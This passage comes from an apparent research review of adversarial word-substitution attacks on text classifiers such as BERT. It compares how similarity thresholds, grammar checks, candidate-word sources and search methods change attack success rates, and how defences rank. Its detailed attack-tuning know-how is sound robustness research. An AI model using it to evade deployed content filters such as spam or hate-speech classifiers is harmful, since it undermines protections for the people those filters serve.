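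The score of 0.433 means that other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its true synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore favours swaps such as "film" to "films". Morris and colleagues give this example from their stricter attack. When the attack made "film" plural in a review beginning "Skip the film", BERT changed its prediction from negative to positive.

Chiang and Lee count most such swaps as invalid because they make the sentence ungrammatical. The grammar checker in the stricter attack was supposed to prevent this. To test the checker, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News texts in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form. The checker then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. But a wrong verb ending rarely changes what a review says about a film, so a flipped prediction can still be a real mistake by the classifier.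 Whether it should count depends on whether the test is meant to include ungrammatical text.

### What sentence encoders miss

Chiang and Lee ran a similar test on USE. In AG News texts that TextFooler had attacked, they replaced one to ten of the words it had changed, using only one type of replacement each time. They compared the results with the originals in the same 15-word windows as TextFooler.

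Antonyms lowered the similarity by about as much as synonyms did, and right-sense synonyms scored no better than wrong-sense ones. Even when random frequent words replaced up to ten of the original words, the average cosine stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. A cosine of 0.80 is below TextFooler's limit of 0.878, so comparing these texts with the original might catch many of them. But TextFooler compares each version with the one before it, which differs by only one word. The scores were higher when Chiang and Lee encoded whole texts instead of windows, and other encoders gave similar results.

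Herel and colleagues attribute the problem with antonyms to USE and BERT learning partly from context, as ordinary word embeddings do. In their example, USE assigns "This movie is so good" a cosine similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad", but 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty". "Tasty" is an odd word for a film, but it keeps the review positive, and any threshold that accepts it also accepts "bad".

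### Attacking the similarity model

If a similarity model accepts a text whose meaning has changed, the attack counts the similarity model's mistake as the classifier's. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) calls such texts second-order adversarial examples. In first-order examples, the intended kind, the similarity model correctly accepts the text and the classifier is wrong.

One of his examples is an SNLI pair in which the second sentence follows from the first. The first sentence says that two bearded men sit side by side. The second changes from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly changes its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but USE gives the two versions a cosine similarity of 0.93. Under a threshold of 0.9, the change would count as a successful attack.

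Morris proposes a way to compare similarity models that doesn't depend on choosing one threshold:

1. At each threshold, run an ordinary attack that replaces words with WordNet synonyms, and record its success rate. These successes count as first-order examples.
2. At the same threshold, run an attack on the similarity model itself. It must replace at least three words with antonyms and still keep the similarity above the threshold. These successes count as second-order examples.
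3. Plot the first success rate against the second for all thresholds. The result is the constraint robustness curve.

A good similarity model has a curve that rises steeply, because it admits many first-order examples before many second-order ones. Morris scores the curve by dividing the area under it by the product of the two highest success rates. For example, if the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 70% and 30%, the score is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. A useless constraint that admits every second-order example at the same threshold scores 0.

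One comparison of USE with BERTScore covered three classifiers and three datasets, using 100 texts per attack. USE scored higher in all nine combinations. Its scores ranged from 0.383 to 0.730, and BERTScore's from 0.290 to 0.590. The smallest gap, for BERT on MR, was 0.383 to 0.382, which is far too small to be meaningful with 100 texts.

Whether BERTScore or USE performs better depends on the test. Morris tested how well each model distinguishes paraphrases from other sentence pairs. BERTScore did better on a dataset whose pairs share most of their words and on SNLI sentences with synonym and antonym swaps. He suggests that BERTScore may be better for changes of one or two words and USE for larger ones. The annotators in the study by Herel and colleagues saw little difference between the two on three of the four datasets. With TextFooler, they accepted 42% of the MR texts that had passed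 a BERTScore check and 43% of those that had passed a USE check.

Morris also found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones at any given threshold, and inferred that most adversarial examples may be real mistakes by the classifier. This inference assumes that WordNet synonyms preserve meaning. Chiang and Lee found that about three quarters of the WordNet substitutions in PWWS attacks had the wrong sense, so many of his first-order examples may have changed the meaning too. His comparison also measures how easily two purpose-built attacks succeed, but the mix of examples in an ordinary attack depends on where it gets its candidate substitutions.

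### An encoder trained on labelled texts

Herel and colleagues tried to improve the similarity measure instead of raising its threshold. Their Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE) combines seven small classifiers, each trained on a different labelled dataset, for tasks such as classifying sentiment or emotion and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each classifier turns a text into a vector, and SPE averages the seven vectors. The attack then compares texts by the cosine similarity of their averaged vectors, with a threshold of 0.95.

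Because the training labels separate positive texts from negative ones, "good" and "bad" should end up far apart. SPE gives the "good" and "bad" film sentences a similarity of 0.63, and the "good" and "tasty" sentences 0.95. The next table shows the share of successful TextFooler attacks that annotators judged similar in meaning with each measure as the sentence check.

| Dataset | USE | BERTScore | SPE |
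|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 43% | 42% | 69% |
| Hate speech tweets | 39% | 57% | 70% |
| Offensive tweets | 27% | 29% | 45% |
| Yelp | 8% | 8% | 42% |

SPE did best on every dataset, and by a wide margin on Yelp, but more than half of the successful attacks on Yelp and on offensive tweets still failed the annotators' check.

Each measure was used with TextFooler at only one threshold, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the encoder and how much to its threshold. SPE also had an advantage on Yelp, because one of its seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews. An encoder built from classifiers mainly detects changes that matter for the labels it was trained on, so it may miss changes in meaning that those labels don't reflect.

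Herel and colleagues chose the seven classifiers from more than 40 by testing combinations on 400 annotated pairs of original and altered texts from Morris and colleagues. Adding more classifiers to the best combination made the results worse. For example, a classifier trained to tell formal English from slang placed synonyms and antonyms close together, because formality has nothing to do with whether a text is positive.

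They also replaced the BERT encoder with SPE in the stricter attack by Morris and colleagues. This attack has strict rules for single words, and annotators accepted 94% of its successful examples on MR, which contains single sentences, but only about 55% on Yelp, which contains long reviews.

### Keeping the label without keeping the meaning

A text can lose its meaning and still keep its correct label. If an attack garbles a football report, the report may be hard to understand but still obviously belong under "sports". Morris and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the reverse, a classifier that distinguishes modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" would keep the meaning but could change the correct label.

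The estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks are invalid is based on whether the altered texts keep their meaning, whereas this report defines robustness in terms of the label. The estimate therefore doesn't imply that the classifier was right to change its prediction in all those cases. Many of the altered texts might be poor English and still expose real mistakes by the classifier.

*LBA*, the July 2026 paper on hard-label attacks, tests directly whether altered texts keep their labels. It has GPT-4o label the texts and state whether it fully understands them. The table shows the results for the paper's own attack on BERT under the tightest query limit.

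| Dataset | Average USE similarity | GPT-4o correct on originals | GPT-4o correct on altered texts | Altered texts "fully understood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.85 | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| AG News | 0.85 | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 0.93 | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 0.97 | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

On AG News, GPT-4o fully understood fewer than one in six altered items but still chose the right topic for 87.4%. Altered MR texts had the same average similarity, but GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell by 25 points. One word can reverse the sentiment of a one-sentence review, whereas many words in a news item usually indicate its topic. A USE threshold that preserves the label in one task may therefore fail to do so in another.

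On AG News, a higher average similarity didn't always mean that GPT-4o labelled more of an attack's texts correctly. HLA, an older attack in the comparison, produced texts with an average similarity of 0.67, and GPT-4o labelled 79.0% of them correctly. HQA-Attack's texts had a higher average similarity, 0.72, but GPT-4o labelled only 73.2% of them correctly.

Ten volunteers also labelled altered texts from MR and IMDB, 50 for each attack on each dataset. For the paper's own attack, they correctly labelled 70.4% of the MR texts and 90.6% of the IMDB texts, close to GPT-4o's figures. They agreed with GPT-4o on which attack was best and which was worst on each dataset. However, the volunteers saw texts made under a looser query limit, so the comparison doesn't show whether they and GPT-4o would agree on individual texts.

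Readers can also get labels right by guessing. MR has only two labels, so if readers recognised the sentiment of 40% of the texts and guessed on the rest, they would still label about 70% correctly. *LBA* doesn't report how the volunteers did on the original texts, which would have provided a baseline.

An alteration can preserve a text's correct label without preserving its meaning. In the paper's example of a high-quality alteration, the attack replaced "notch" with "buttocks" in the phrase "top notch" in a positive restaurant review. A reader would probably still call the review positive, but few would agree that the sentence means the same thing.

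A language model used as a judge can also make the kind of mistake that Morris describes for similarity models. When GPT-4o gives an altered MR sentence the wrong label, the attack may have changed the sentiment, or it may have fooled GPT-4o as well as BERT. GPT-4o already mislabelled 8.5% of the unaltered MR sentences. To separate these cases, human readers would have to label the same altered texts, with "unclear" as an option.

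## Experiments that change all constraints together

A sweep changes one constraint, but published attacks usually differ in several at once. Some researchers have replaced all of an attack's constraints while keeping its search method and the classifier, and others have replaced the search method while keeping the constraints. These experiments help separate the effects of an attack's constraints from those of its search method.

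### TextFooler with stricter constraints

TFAdjusted is the stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built with thresholds from human ratings. It keeps TextFooler's search but sets the word threshold at 0.9 and the sentence threshold at 0.98, and it adds a grammar checker. Morris and colleagues ran TFAdjusted against BERT, then repeated the attack, removing one of these constraints each time. The table shows the attack success rates.

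| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without word threshold | Without sentence threshold | Without grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |

The stricter constraints lowered the success rate by 71 to 88 percentage points. In a random sample of ten MR sentences, TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one, a lukewarm review that credits a film with "some clever bits". TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens" and TFAdjusted changed it to "traits", and both changes flipped BERT's prediction from negative to positive. BERT had been only 60.8% confident in the original label, so this sentence was easier to flip than most.

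Morris and colleagues probably took the TextFooler success rates for IMDB, Yelp and MR from the original paper by Jin and colleagues, because they exactly match the rates calculated from the accuracies published there. That paper used a separately trained copy of BERT. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on MR themselves, it succeeded on 91.1% of the texts, not 86.6%. With that result, the drop on MR is 80.5 points instead of 76.0.

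Removing the word threshold had the largest effect on every dataset, and removing the grammar check had the smallest. The grammar check would probably matter more in an attack with looser constraints. TextFooler introduced grammatical errors in 52.8% of its successful attacks on IMDB reviews, but with both similarity thresholds in place, the grammar check prevented only about one more successful attack per hundred reviews.

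The constraints' separate effects don't add up to their combined effect. On MR, removing the constraints one at a time raised the success rate by 42.3, 18.1 and 1.0 points. These gains total 61.4 points, less than the drop from changing all the constraints together. On IMDB, the three gains total 105.4 points, more than the combined drop of 71.1. One reason is that removing the word threshold makes the attack looser than TextFooler, which still requires a similarity of 0.5. Another is that the constraints overlap, since a bad replacement may fail two checks.

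On IMDB, the attack with a sentence threshold of 0.98 and no word threshold still succeeded on 87.1% of the reviews, slightly more than TextFooler. A sentence threshold that looks very strict can therefore have little effect if nothing limits the individual words.

### Search methods under equal constraints

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues reported for the genetic attack, but TextFooler's constraints were also looser. To separate the effect of the search method from that of the constraints, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on 1,000 MR sentences under the same constraints.

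| Constraints | Greedy search: success | Greedy search: queries | Genetic search: success | Genetic search: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.1% | 77 | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | 10.6% | 27 | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did better than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints. But the genetic search needed 42 times as many queries under TextFooler's constraints and 164 times as many under the stricter ones, where its lead of 1.4 points is small enough to be chance. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by about 80 points, compared with less than four for changing the search.

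Search can matter much more than that. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared ten search procedures on 500 MR sentences and 1,000 Yelp reviews, with every similarity threshold set to 0.9. The next table compares TextFooler's procedure, which ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, with the most successful of the ten. These were beam search, which keeps several promising texts at each step, and particle swarm optimisation (PSO), which moves a population of altered texts towards the best ones found so far.

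| Dataset | Source of replacements | TextFooler's search | Best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Counter-fitted embeddings | 17.0% | 21.8% |
| MR | WordNet | 54.0% | 65.8% |
| MR | HowNet | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Yelp | Counter-fitted embeddings | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Yelp | WordNet | 54.3% | 74.9% |
| Yelp | HowNet | 91.9% | 96.6% |

On MR, a better search added about five points with counter-fitted embeddings but 29 with HowNet, probably because the embeddings permit so few texts that even a simple search tries most of them. A greedy search that tests every permitted replacement at every step needed 35 queries per success with the embeddings and 214 with HowNet. With the embeddings, replacing words in random order (17.6%) worked as well as TextFooler's ranking.

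The choice of search method also matters little when the constraints are so loose that nearly any search succeeds, as with HowNet on Yelp or TextFooler's own constraints on MR. It matters most under moderate constraints, such as those in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, which used at most five HowNet candidates per word. On MR, TextFooler's search succeeded on 33.8% of the sentences that BERT had classified correctly, compared with 60.7% for a particle swarm search and 65.0% for Yang and colleagues' own method.

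The rows for different sources also differ in their constraints, so they don't isolate the effect of the source. Yoo and colleagues applied the word threshold only to the counter-fitted embeddings, because they assumed that words from a curated database are already similar in meaning. They also checked whole texts with USE for WordNet and with BERTScore for the other two sources. The difference between 17.0% and 53.6% on MR therefore reflects both the source and the missing word threshold.

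### Comparing with the original text

TextFooler's sentence check allows an angle of 28.6 degrees between each version of a text and the one before it, so small changes can add up. If every step moves the encoding in the same direction, the similarity to the original can fall as follows:

| Changes | Largest angle from the original | Lowest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6° | 0.88 |
| 2 | 57.3° | 0.54 |
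| 3 | 85.9° | 0.07 |

Real changes don't all move the encoding in the same direction, so this is a limit rather than a prediction. To measure the actual effect, Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts each from AG News and Yelp, using only Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. They then changed the check to always compare the altered text with the original, and tried several pairs of thresholds. The success rates below are for BERT without any defence.

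| Word threshold | Sentence threshold (cosine) | Compared with | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | – | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Previous version | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Original | 24.95% | 49.22% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.52% | 42.59% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.51% | 11.09% |

Removing TextFooler's usual sentence check raised the attack's success rate by only 3.8 points on AG News and 0.9 on Yelp. Keeping the threshold but using the original text as the reference lowered the rate by 60 points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. Both versions of the check use the same threshold, so a paper that reports only thresholds would describe the two attacks identically.

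The effect may be larger on AG News because TextFooler changes more of each text there, which makes the text more likely to drift from the original. In a separate run on the training texts, Hauser and colleagues found that the attack replaced 24% of the words on AG News and 16% on Yelp.

Once the check used the original text, modest increases in the thresholds removed many of the successful attacks. Raising the sentence threshold from 0.85 to 0.90, which reduces the permitted angle from 31.8 to 25.8 degrees, cut the number of successes by about half on AG News and two fifths on Yelp. Raising the word threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 then removed about a third of the remaining successes on AG News and more than half on Yelp.

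### One word threshold for four attacks

Hauser and colleagues also added TextFooler's word threshold of 0.5 to three attacks that had no such rule.

| Attack | AG News: usual constraints | AG News: word threshold added | Yelp: usual constraints | Yelp: word threshold added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |
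| TextFooler | 84.99% | 84.99% (already applied) | 90.47% | 90.47% (already applied) |

On Yelp, TextFooler ranked third of the four attacks under the usual constraints, but first by a wide margin when all four used the same word-similarity threshold. The shared threshold favours TextFooler because it takes its candidate words from the same embeddings that measure word similarity. The other attacks take theirs from WordNet or from BERT's predictions, and the threshold rejects most of those words. BAE also has a strict sentence check, which left it with almost no replacements to try. On AG News, BAE's success rate was 0.32%, or about three texts.

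To have the same search space, attacks need the same source of candidates as well as the same threshold.

### Eight attacks in three search spaces

Zhan and colleagues gave eight attacks a common source. In 2024 they ran each attack against BERT with its own constraints, then replaced the whole search space with one of two standard ones:

- The strict space takes up to 20 candidates per word from HowNet, requires a BERTScore of at least 0.95 and protects stop words.
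- The loose space takes up to 20 candidates per word from RoBERTa's predictions and applies no similarity, grammar or stop-word rule.

Neither space has a word-similarity threshold or a part-of-speech rule. Each success rate in the table is an average of two runs on 500 texts. Faster-GA and Improved-GA are variants of the genetic attack.

| Attack | AG News: own | AG News: strict | AG News: loose | MR: own | MR: strict | MR: loose |
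|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | 56.84% | 25.61% | 94.04% | 90.11% | 47.48% | 99.96% |
| TextBugger | 54.38% | 10.84% | 87.26% | 58.71% | 27.63% | 98.36% |
| TextFooler | 50.63% | 8.33% | 85.15% | 71.84% | 28.71% | 96.42% |
| PWWS | 46.46% | 20.77% | 82.11% | 80.16% | 42.14% | 98.77% |
| Improved-GA | 32.98% | 21.07% | 50.18% | 78.28% | 49.94% | 95.88% |
| Genetic attack | 25.96% | 14.84% | 37.19% | 52.39% | 32.58% | 74.92% |
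| BAE | 17.87% | 9.66% | 81.62% | 61.34% | 29.76% | 96.55% |
| Faster-GA | 16.49% | 20.91% | 41.75% | 43.08% | 51.93% | 92.57% |

On AG News, TextFooler ranked third with its own constraints, last in the strict space and third again in the loose one. A researcher who tested only the strict space would conclude that it is the weakest of the eight attacks.

BAE, TextBugger and TextFooler all rank words by importance and replace them in that order. With their own constraints, their success rates on AG News ranged from 17.87% to 54.38%. The rates ranged only from 8.33% to 10.84% in the strict search space, and from 81.62% to 87.26% in the loose one. So nearly all of the difference between these three attacks came from their search spaces.

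The other attacks, which search differently, didn't converge in the same way. Their success rates in the loose space on AG News still ranged from 37.19% to 94.04%. Some of that spread is because Zhan and colleagues saved time by running PSO and the three genetic attacks with populations of 10 for 10 rounds, while the original papers used populations of 60 for 20 rounds. The full versions would probably succeed more often, particularly on longer texts.

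The names "strict" and "loose" are only approximate. Faster-GA did better in the strict space than with its own constraints on both datasets, because it normally takes just eight candidates from the counter-fitted embeddings, and HowNet provides different words. The strict space includes some texts that the original constraints ruled out, so this result is consistent with the rule that tightening a constraint can't lower robust accuracy.

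TextFooler's success rate on AG News differs by 77 points between the two spaces. The spaces differ in where the replacement words come from, how the attack checks the whole text and whether it may change stop words, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

Zhan and colleagues recommend the loose space for evaluating a model's robustness because it produces many adversarial examples. This recommendation is questionable because the loose space has no constraint that would reject replacing "good" with "bad", a swap that RoBERTa, like BERT, can suggest. A classifier that correctly changed its prediction after that swap would count as fooled.

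### Five results for one attack

With these experiments, it's possible to compare results for TextFooler against undefended BERT on AG News across papers. Every row below uses TextFooler's search.

| Success rate | Experiment | Candidates per word | Word threshold | Sentence check | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.99% | Hauser and colleagues, usual constraints | 50, counter-fitted embeddings | 0.5 | USE, cosine 0.878, previous version | None |
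| 79.6% | Li and colleagues | 50, GloVe or counter-fitted embeddings | None listed | USE, 0.84 | 30% budget, query limit |
| 50.63% | Zhan and colleagues, own constraints | 50, counter-fitted embeddings | 0.5 | USE, 0.5 | None |
| 24.95% | Hauser and colleagues, corrected check | 50, counter-fitted embeddings | 0.5 | USE, cosine 0.878, original text | None |
| 8.33% | Zhan and colleagues, strict space | 20, HowNet | None | BERTScore, 0.95 | None |

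The change in reference text explains the gap between 84.99% and 24.95%, because the same team attacked the same kind of model with the same thresholds and changed nothing else. The gap between 50.63% and 8.33% also comes from the settings, since Zhan and colleagues kept the search and the model the same, but they changed several rules at once, so we can't tell how much each rule contributed.

The settings may explain the five-point gap between 84.99% and 79.6%. Li and colleagues set a 30% budget, which probably rules out some of TextFooler's successes. Their candidates may also have been different. They name GloVe when they describe the attacks, but counter-fitted vectors when they describe the defence experiments that produced the 79.6%. The two teams also trained separate copies of BERT, which alone could account for a gap of this size.

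The 34-point gap between 84.99% and 50.63% remains unexplained. Both teams list 50 candidates and a word threshold of 0.5. Zhan and colleagues list a sentence threshold of 0.5, which may be the number from TextFooler's original code, equivalent to a cosine of 0.878. If it is an ordinary cosine instead, it is looser than 0.878 and should make the attack more successful.

Zhan and colleagues may have compared each version with the original text, as their definition of the constraint suggests. With a loose threshold, that comparison could plausibly give a result between 24.95% and 88.79%. But this can't be the only difference between the two experiments, because PWWS has no sentence check and its success rate on AG News was also much lower in the 2024 experiments, at 46.46% compared with 64.95%.

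A more robust copy of BERT could explain lower rates for both attacks, but BAE did slightly better in the 2024 experiments (17.87% compared with 14.27%). Zhan and colleagues list a looser sentence threshold for BAE, 0.8 instead of 0.936, which may have offset the effect of a more robust model. To find the cause, someone would have to run both teams' code on the same copy of BERT.

The settings that produced the 24.95% and 8.33% figures can't be ranked by strictness, because they draw words from different sources and each allows texts that the other forbids. The lower figure doesn't show that BERT is more robust than the higher one suggests, or that the constraints behind it preserve meaning better.

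### Whether BERT is robust

In "BERT is Robust!", Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.90, TextFooler has a success rate of 7.51% on AG News, which lowers BERT's accuracy from 94.57% to about 87.5%. Morris and colleagues more cautiously call models "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks" when the attacks have to preserve meaning and grammar.

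The word "current" is important because a low success rate may only mean that the search failed. Hauser and colleagues used only TextFooler's greedy search for their strictest tests. How much this matters depends on how many texts the constraints allow.

On MR, TFAdjusted allows very few altered versions of each sentence. The greedy search used an average of 27 queries per sentence. An average sentence has 20 words, so ranking them takes about 20 queries, plus one for the original, which leaves roughly six for testing replacements. Even if all six replaced different words, they would give only 2⁶ − 1 = 63 altered versions of the sentence. The genetic search made more than 4,000 queries but succeeded on only 12.0% of the sentences. It probably tried most of the permitted texts, so a better search is unlikely to find many more adversarial examples. Exhaustive testing, which Yang and colleagues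 used for small budgets, could confirm this with little computation.

The objection is stronger for longer texts. With counter-fitted embeddings and thresholds of 0.9, the best search in the comparison by Yoo and colleagues succeeded on 47.2% of Yelp reviews, about 1.4 times the 33.7% for TextFooler's search. Applying the same ratio to the strictest Yelp test by Hauser and colleagues would raise the success rate from 11.09% to about 15.5%. This extrapolation is rough, but even doubling the number of successes would leave the rate far below TextFooler's original 90.47%.

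PSO is also stronger when the candidates come from HowNet. In the strict space on AG News, it succeeded on 25.61% of the texts, while TextFooler succeeded on 8.33% under the same constraints. TextFooler alone would therefore have missed at least two thirds of the vulnerable texts.

A better search therefore weakens the claim that BERT is robust, but its success rates are still below the 80% to 90% that the original attacks reported. The claim that BERT is more robust than those rates suggest holds up well for swaps between close neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings. All of the results in this section are for BERT, so they don't show whether the same is true of newer and larger classifiers.

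The choice of candidate words is a bigger problem for the claim than the search. On SNLI, TFAdjusted succeeded on only 7.2% of the texts, but Yang and colleagues tested exhaustively, with no more than five candidates per word, and found a one-word adversarial example for 71.4%. Finding a one-word change takes no clever search, so most of that gap must come from the words each attack may use. The 71.4% is good evidence that BERT is fragile on SNLI only if readers would accept most of the HowNet replacements, and neither team collected human ratings of them.

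## Whether comparisons of defences and models survive a change of setting

Most readers of robustness figures want to compare classifiers. A team choosing a spam filter needs to know which of two candidates copes better with reworded messages, and it matters less whether the better one scores 40% or 60% under some attack. Testing both in one setting may not be enough to choose between them, because the winner in one setting may lose in another. Robustness curves can cross as the constraints change, like those of the two invented classifiers whose order depends on the budget.

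Comparisons of defences, which are methods of making a classifier more robust, have the same problem. A defence may work well against some replacement words and poorly against others. It may also lower clean accuracy, which matters more in settings where few attacks succeed.

### Eleven defences under three attacks

Li and colleagues built their 2021 benchmark because earlier papers had tested each defence in a different setting. They applied eleven defences to BERT and attacked each version under the same limits. The table shows accuracy under attack on 1,000 AG News texts.

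| Defence | Approach | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | Trains on adversarial examples | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| MixADA | Trains on adversarial examples and blends of examples | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% |
| PGD-K | Shifts word vectors during training | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| FreeLB | Shifts word vectors during training | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
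| TA-VAT | Shifts word vectors during training | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% |
| InfoBERT | Shifts word vectors during training | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% |
| DNE | Trains on the region between synonyms' vectors | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| ASCC | Trains on the region between synonyms' vectors | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% |
| SAFER | Combines copies with random synonyms | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| RanMASK | Combines copies with random words hidden | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
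| FreeLB++ | FreeLB with larger shifts | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

Adversarial data augmentation raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6%. The method has an advantage over the others because the defender must know which attack to expect before generating the training examples.

During training, FreeLB shifts the word vectors in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, but keeps the shifts within a small distance. It reached 31.6%. Li and colleagues removed the distance limit and let the shifts add up over 30 steps, and the resulting method, FreeLB++, reached 51.5%.

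FreeLB++ also came first under TextBugger, but only seventh under BERT-Attack, behind ordinary FreeLB. With 1,000 texts, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so many defences with adjacent ranks could swap places by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the change at the top, where FreeLB++ leads RanMASK by 13.6 points under TextFooler but trails it by 7.7 under BERT-Attack.

The eleven defences rank similarly under TextFooler and TextBugger, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but the correlation between their rankings under TextFooler and BERT-Attack is only 0.24. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The source of the replacement words may explain the difference, since TextFooler and TextBugger take theirs from word embeddings, while BERT-Attack uses BERT's predictions.

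Another experiment by Li and colleagues fits this explanation for FreeLB but not for PGD-K. When they raised FreeLB's limit on the shifts from 0.01 to 1, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 45.8% under TextFooler but fell from 43.6% to 42.5% under BERT-Attack. Larger shifts thus helped FreeLB against TextFooler, which replaces words with neighbours in an embedding space, but not against BERT-Attack, which uses BERT's suggestions.

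The same change raised PGD-K's accuracy from 21.8% to 45.2% under TextFooler and from 31.5% to 45.3% under BERT-Attack. PGD-K is last in the table's TextFooler column, but with the higher limit it would have been second. A defence's rank therefore depends on its training settings as well as on the attack's constraints.

The order was much more stable on IMDB. FreeLB++ came first and SAFER second under all three attacks, and the rank correlation between TextFooler and BERT-Attack was 0.85. But the TextFooler rankings on AG News and IMDB were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). Data augmentation, for example, was second on AG News and tied for last on IMDB. The benchmark's budgets also differ between the two datasets, so the change in order could come from the budget, the length of the texts or the task.

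### Synonym lists and voting

SAFER, DNE and ASCC all rely on a list of synonyms for each word. Li and colleagues built the defenders' lists from GloVe and the attackers' lists from the counter-fitted embeddings. About 70% of the words in the defenders' lists also appeared in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words, the attackers' lists contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

They then repeated the test with the attackers' lists in the defenders' hands. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on AG News.

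| Defence | Separate synonym lists | Attacker's synonym lists |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |

With access to the attacker's lists of replacement words, all three defences would overtake data augmentation and rank just below FreeLB++. Li and colleagues recommend testing without this access, since a real attacker can use any words. Changing an attack's source of candidates or its word-similarity threshold also changes how much its replacements overlap with the defender's lists, so the ranking of these defences could change even without retraining.

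SAFER and RanMASK can also rise in the ranking by making the attack's search less effective. Both classify many randomly altered copies of a text. The benchmark averages the scores for these copies, but the defences can instead count each copy's label as one vote. With voting, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6% for SAFER, and from 21.5% to 68.6% for a version of RanMASK that hides only 5% of the words. Both are well above FreeLB++'s 51.5%.

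When a defence takes a vote over lightly altered copies of a text, the copies nearly always get the same label, so changing one word hardly moves the share of votes. A greedy search then has little to show which replacements are bringing it closer to success. Voting may therefore raise accuracy under attack without making the classifier much more robust. Li and colleagues advise researchers to average the copies' scores instead of counting votes when they compare defences.

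### One defence in five settings

Hauser and colleagues tested, in several settings, a defence that augments the training data without running an attack. For each batch of training texts, it finds the 40% of words that matter most to the prediction, leaving out stop words, and replaces them with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings. The model then trains on both the original and altered texts.

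The table shows TextFooler's success rate with and without this augmentation. Wherever there is a sentence threshold, the attack compares each version with the original text.

| Word threshold | Sentence threshold | AG News: undefended | AG News: augmented | Relative cut | Yelp: undefended | Yelp: augmented | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.79% | 55.58% | 37% | 91.40% | 38.46% | 58% |
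| 0.5 | 0.878 | 24.95% | 16.11% | 35% | 49.22% | 13.74% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.52% | 10.79% | 52% | 42.59% | 10.34% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.63% | 7.12% | 39% | 25.18% | 7.78% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.51% | 4.50% | 40% | 11.09% | 2.87% | 74% |

The augmented model did better than ordinary BERT in all five settings on both datasets, but its advantage varied widely. On AG News, augmentation lowered the attack success rate by 33.2 points in the loosest setting and 3.0 in the strictest. On Yelp, the reductions were 52.9 and 8.2 points.

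The relative cut varied much less, from 35% to 52% on AG News and from 58% to 76% on Yelp. If a defence blocks a fixed share of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, its gain in percentage points is proportional to the attack's success rate without the defence. A defence tested in a loose setting will then show a larger gain than an equally good one tested in a strict setting.

Relative reductions in attack success are less precise in strict settings, where few attacks succeed. The strictest AG News comparison is between about 71 successful attacks and 43, so chance alone could move the 40% reduction by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

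Hauser and colleagues always set the word threshold in training to match the attack's. The results in the augmented column therefore come from models trained with different thresholds, not from one model tested against five attacks. In practice, a defender has to choose a threshold without knowing the attacker's, and this experiment doesn't test what happens when the two differ.

Hauser and colleagues also compared augmentation with a much slower method that generates adversarial examples throughout training. On AG News, the slower method did better, with TextFooler succeeding 34.54% of the time against it and 52.37% against augmentation. On Yelp, augmentation did better, with a success rate of 29.79% compared with 59.52% for the slower method, although they had to stop the slower training early there because of the computation it required.

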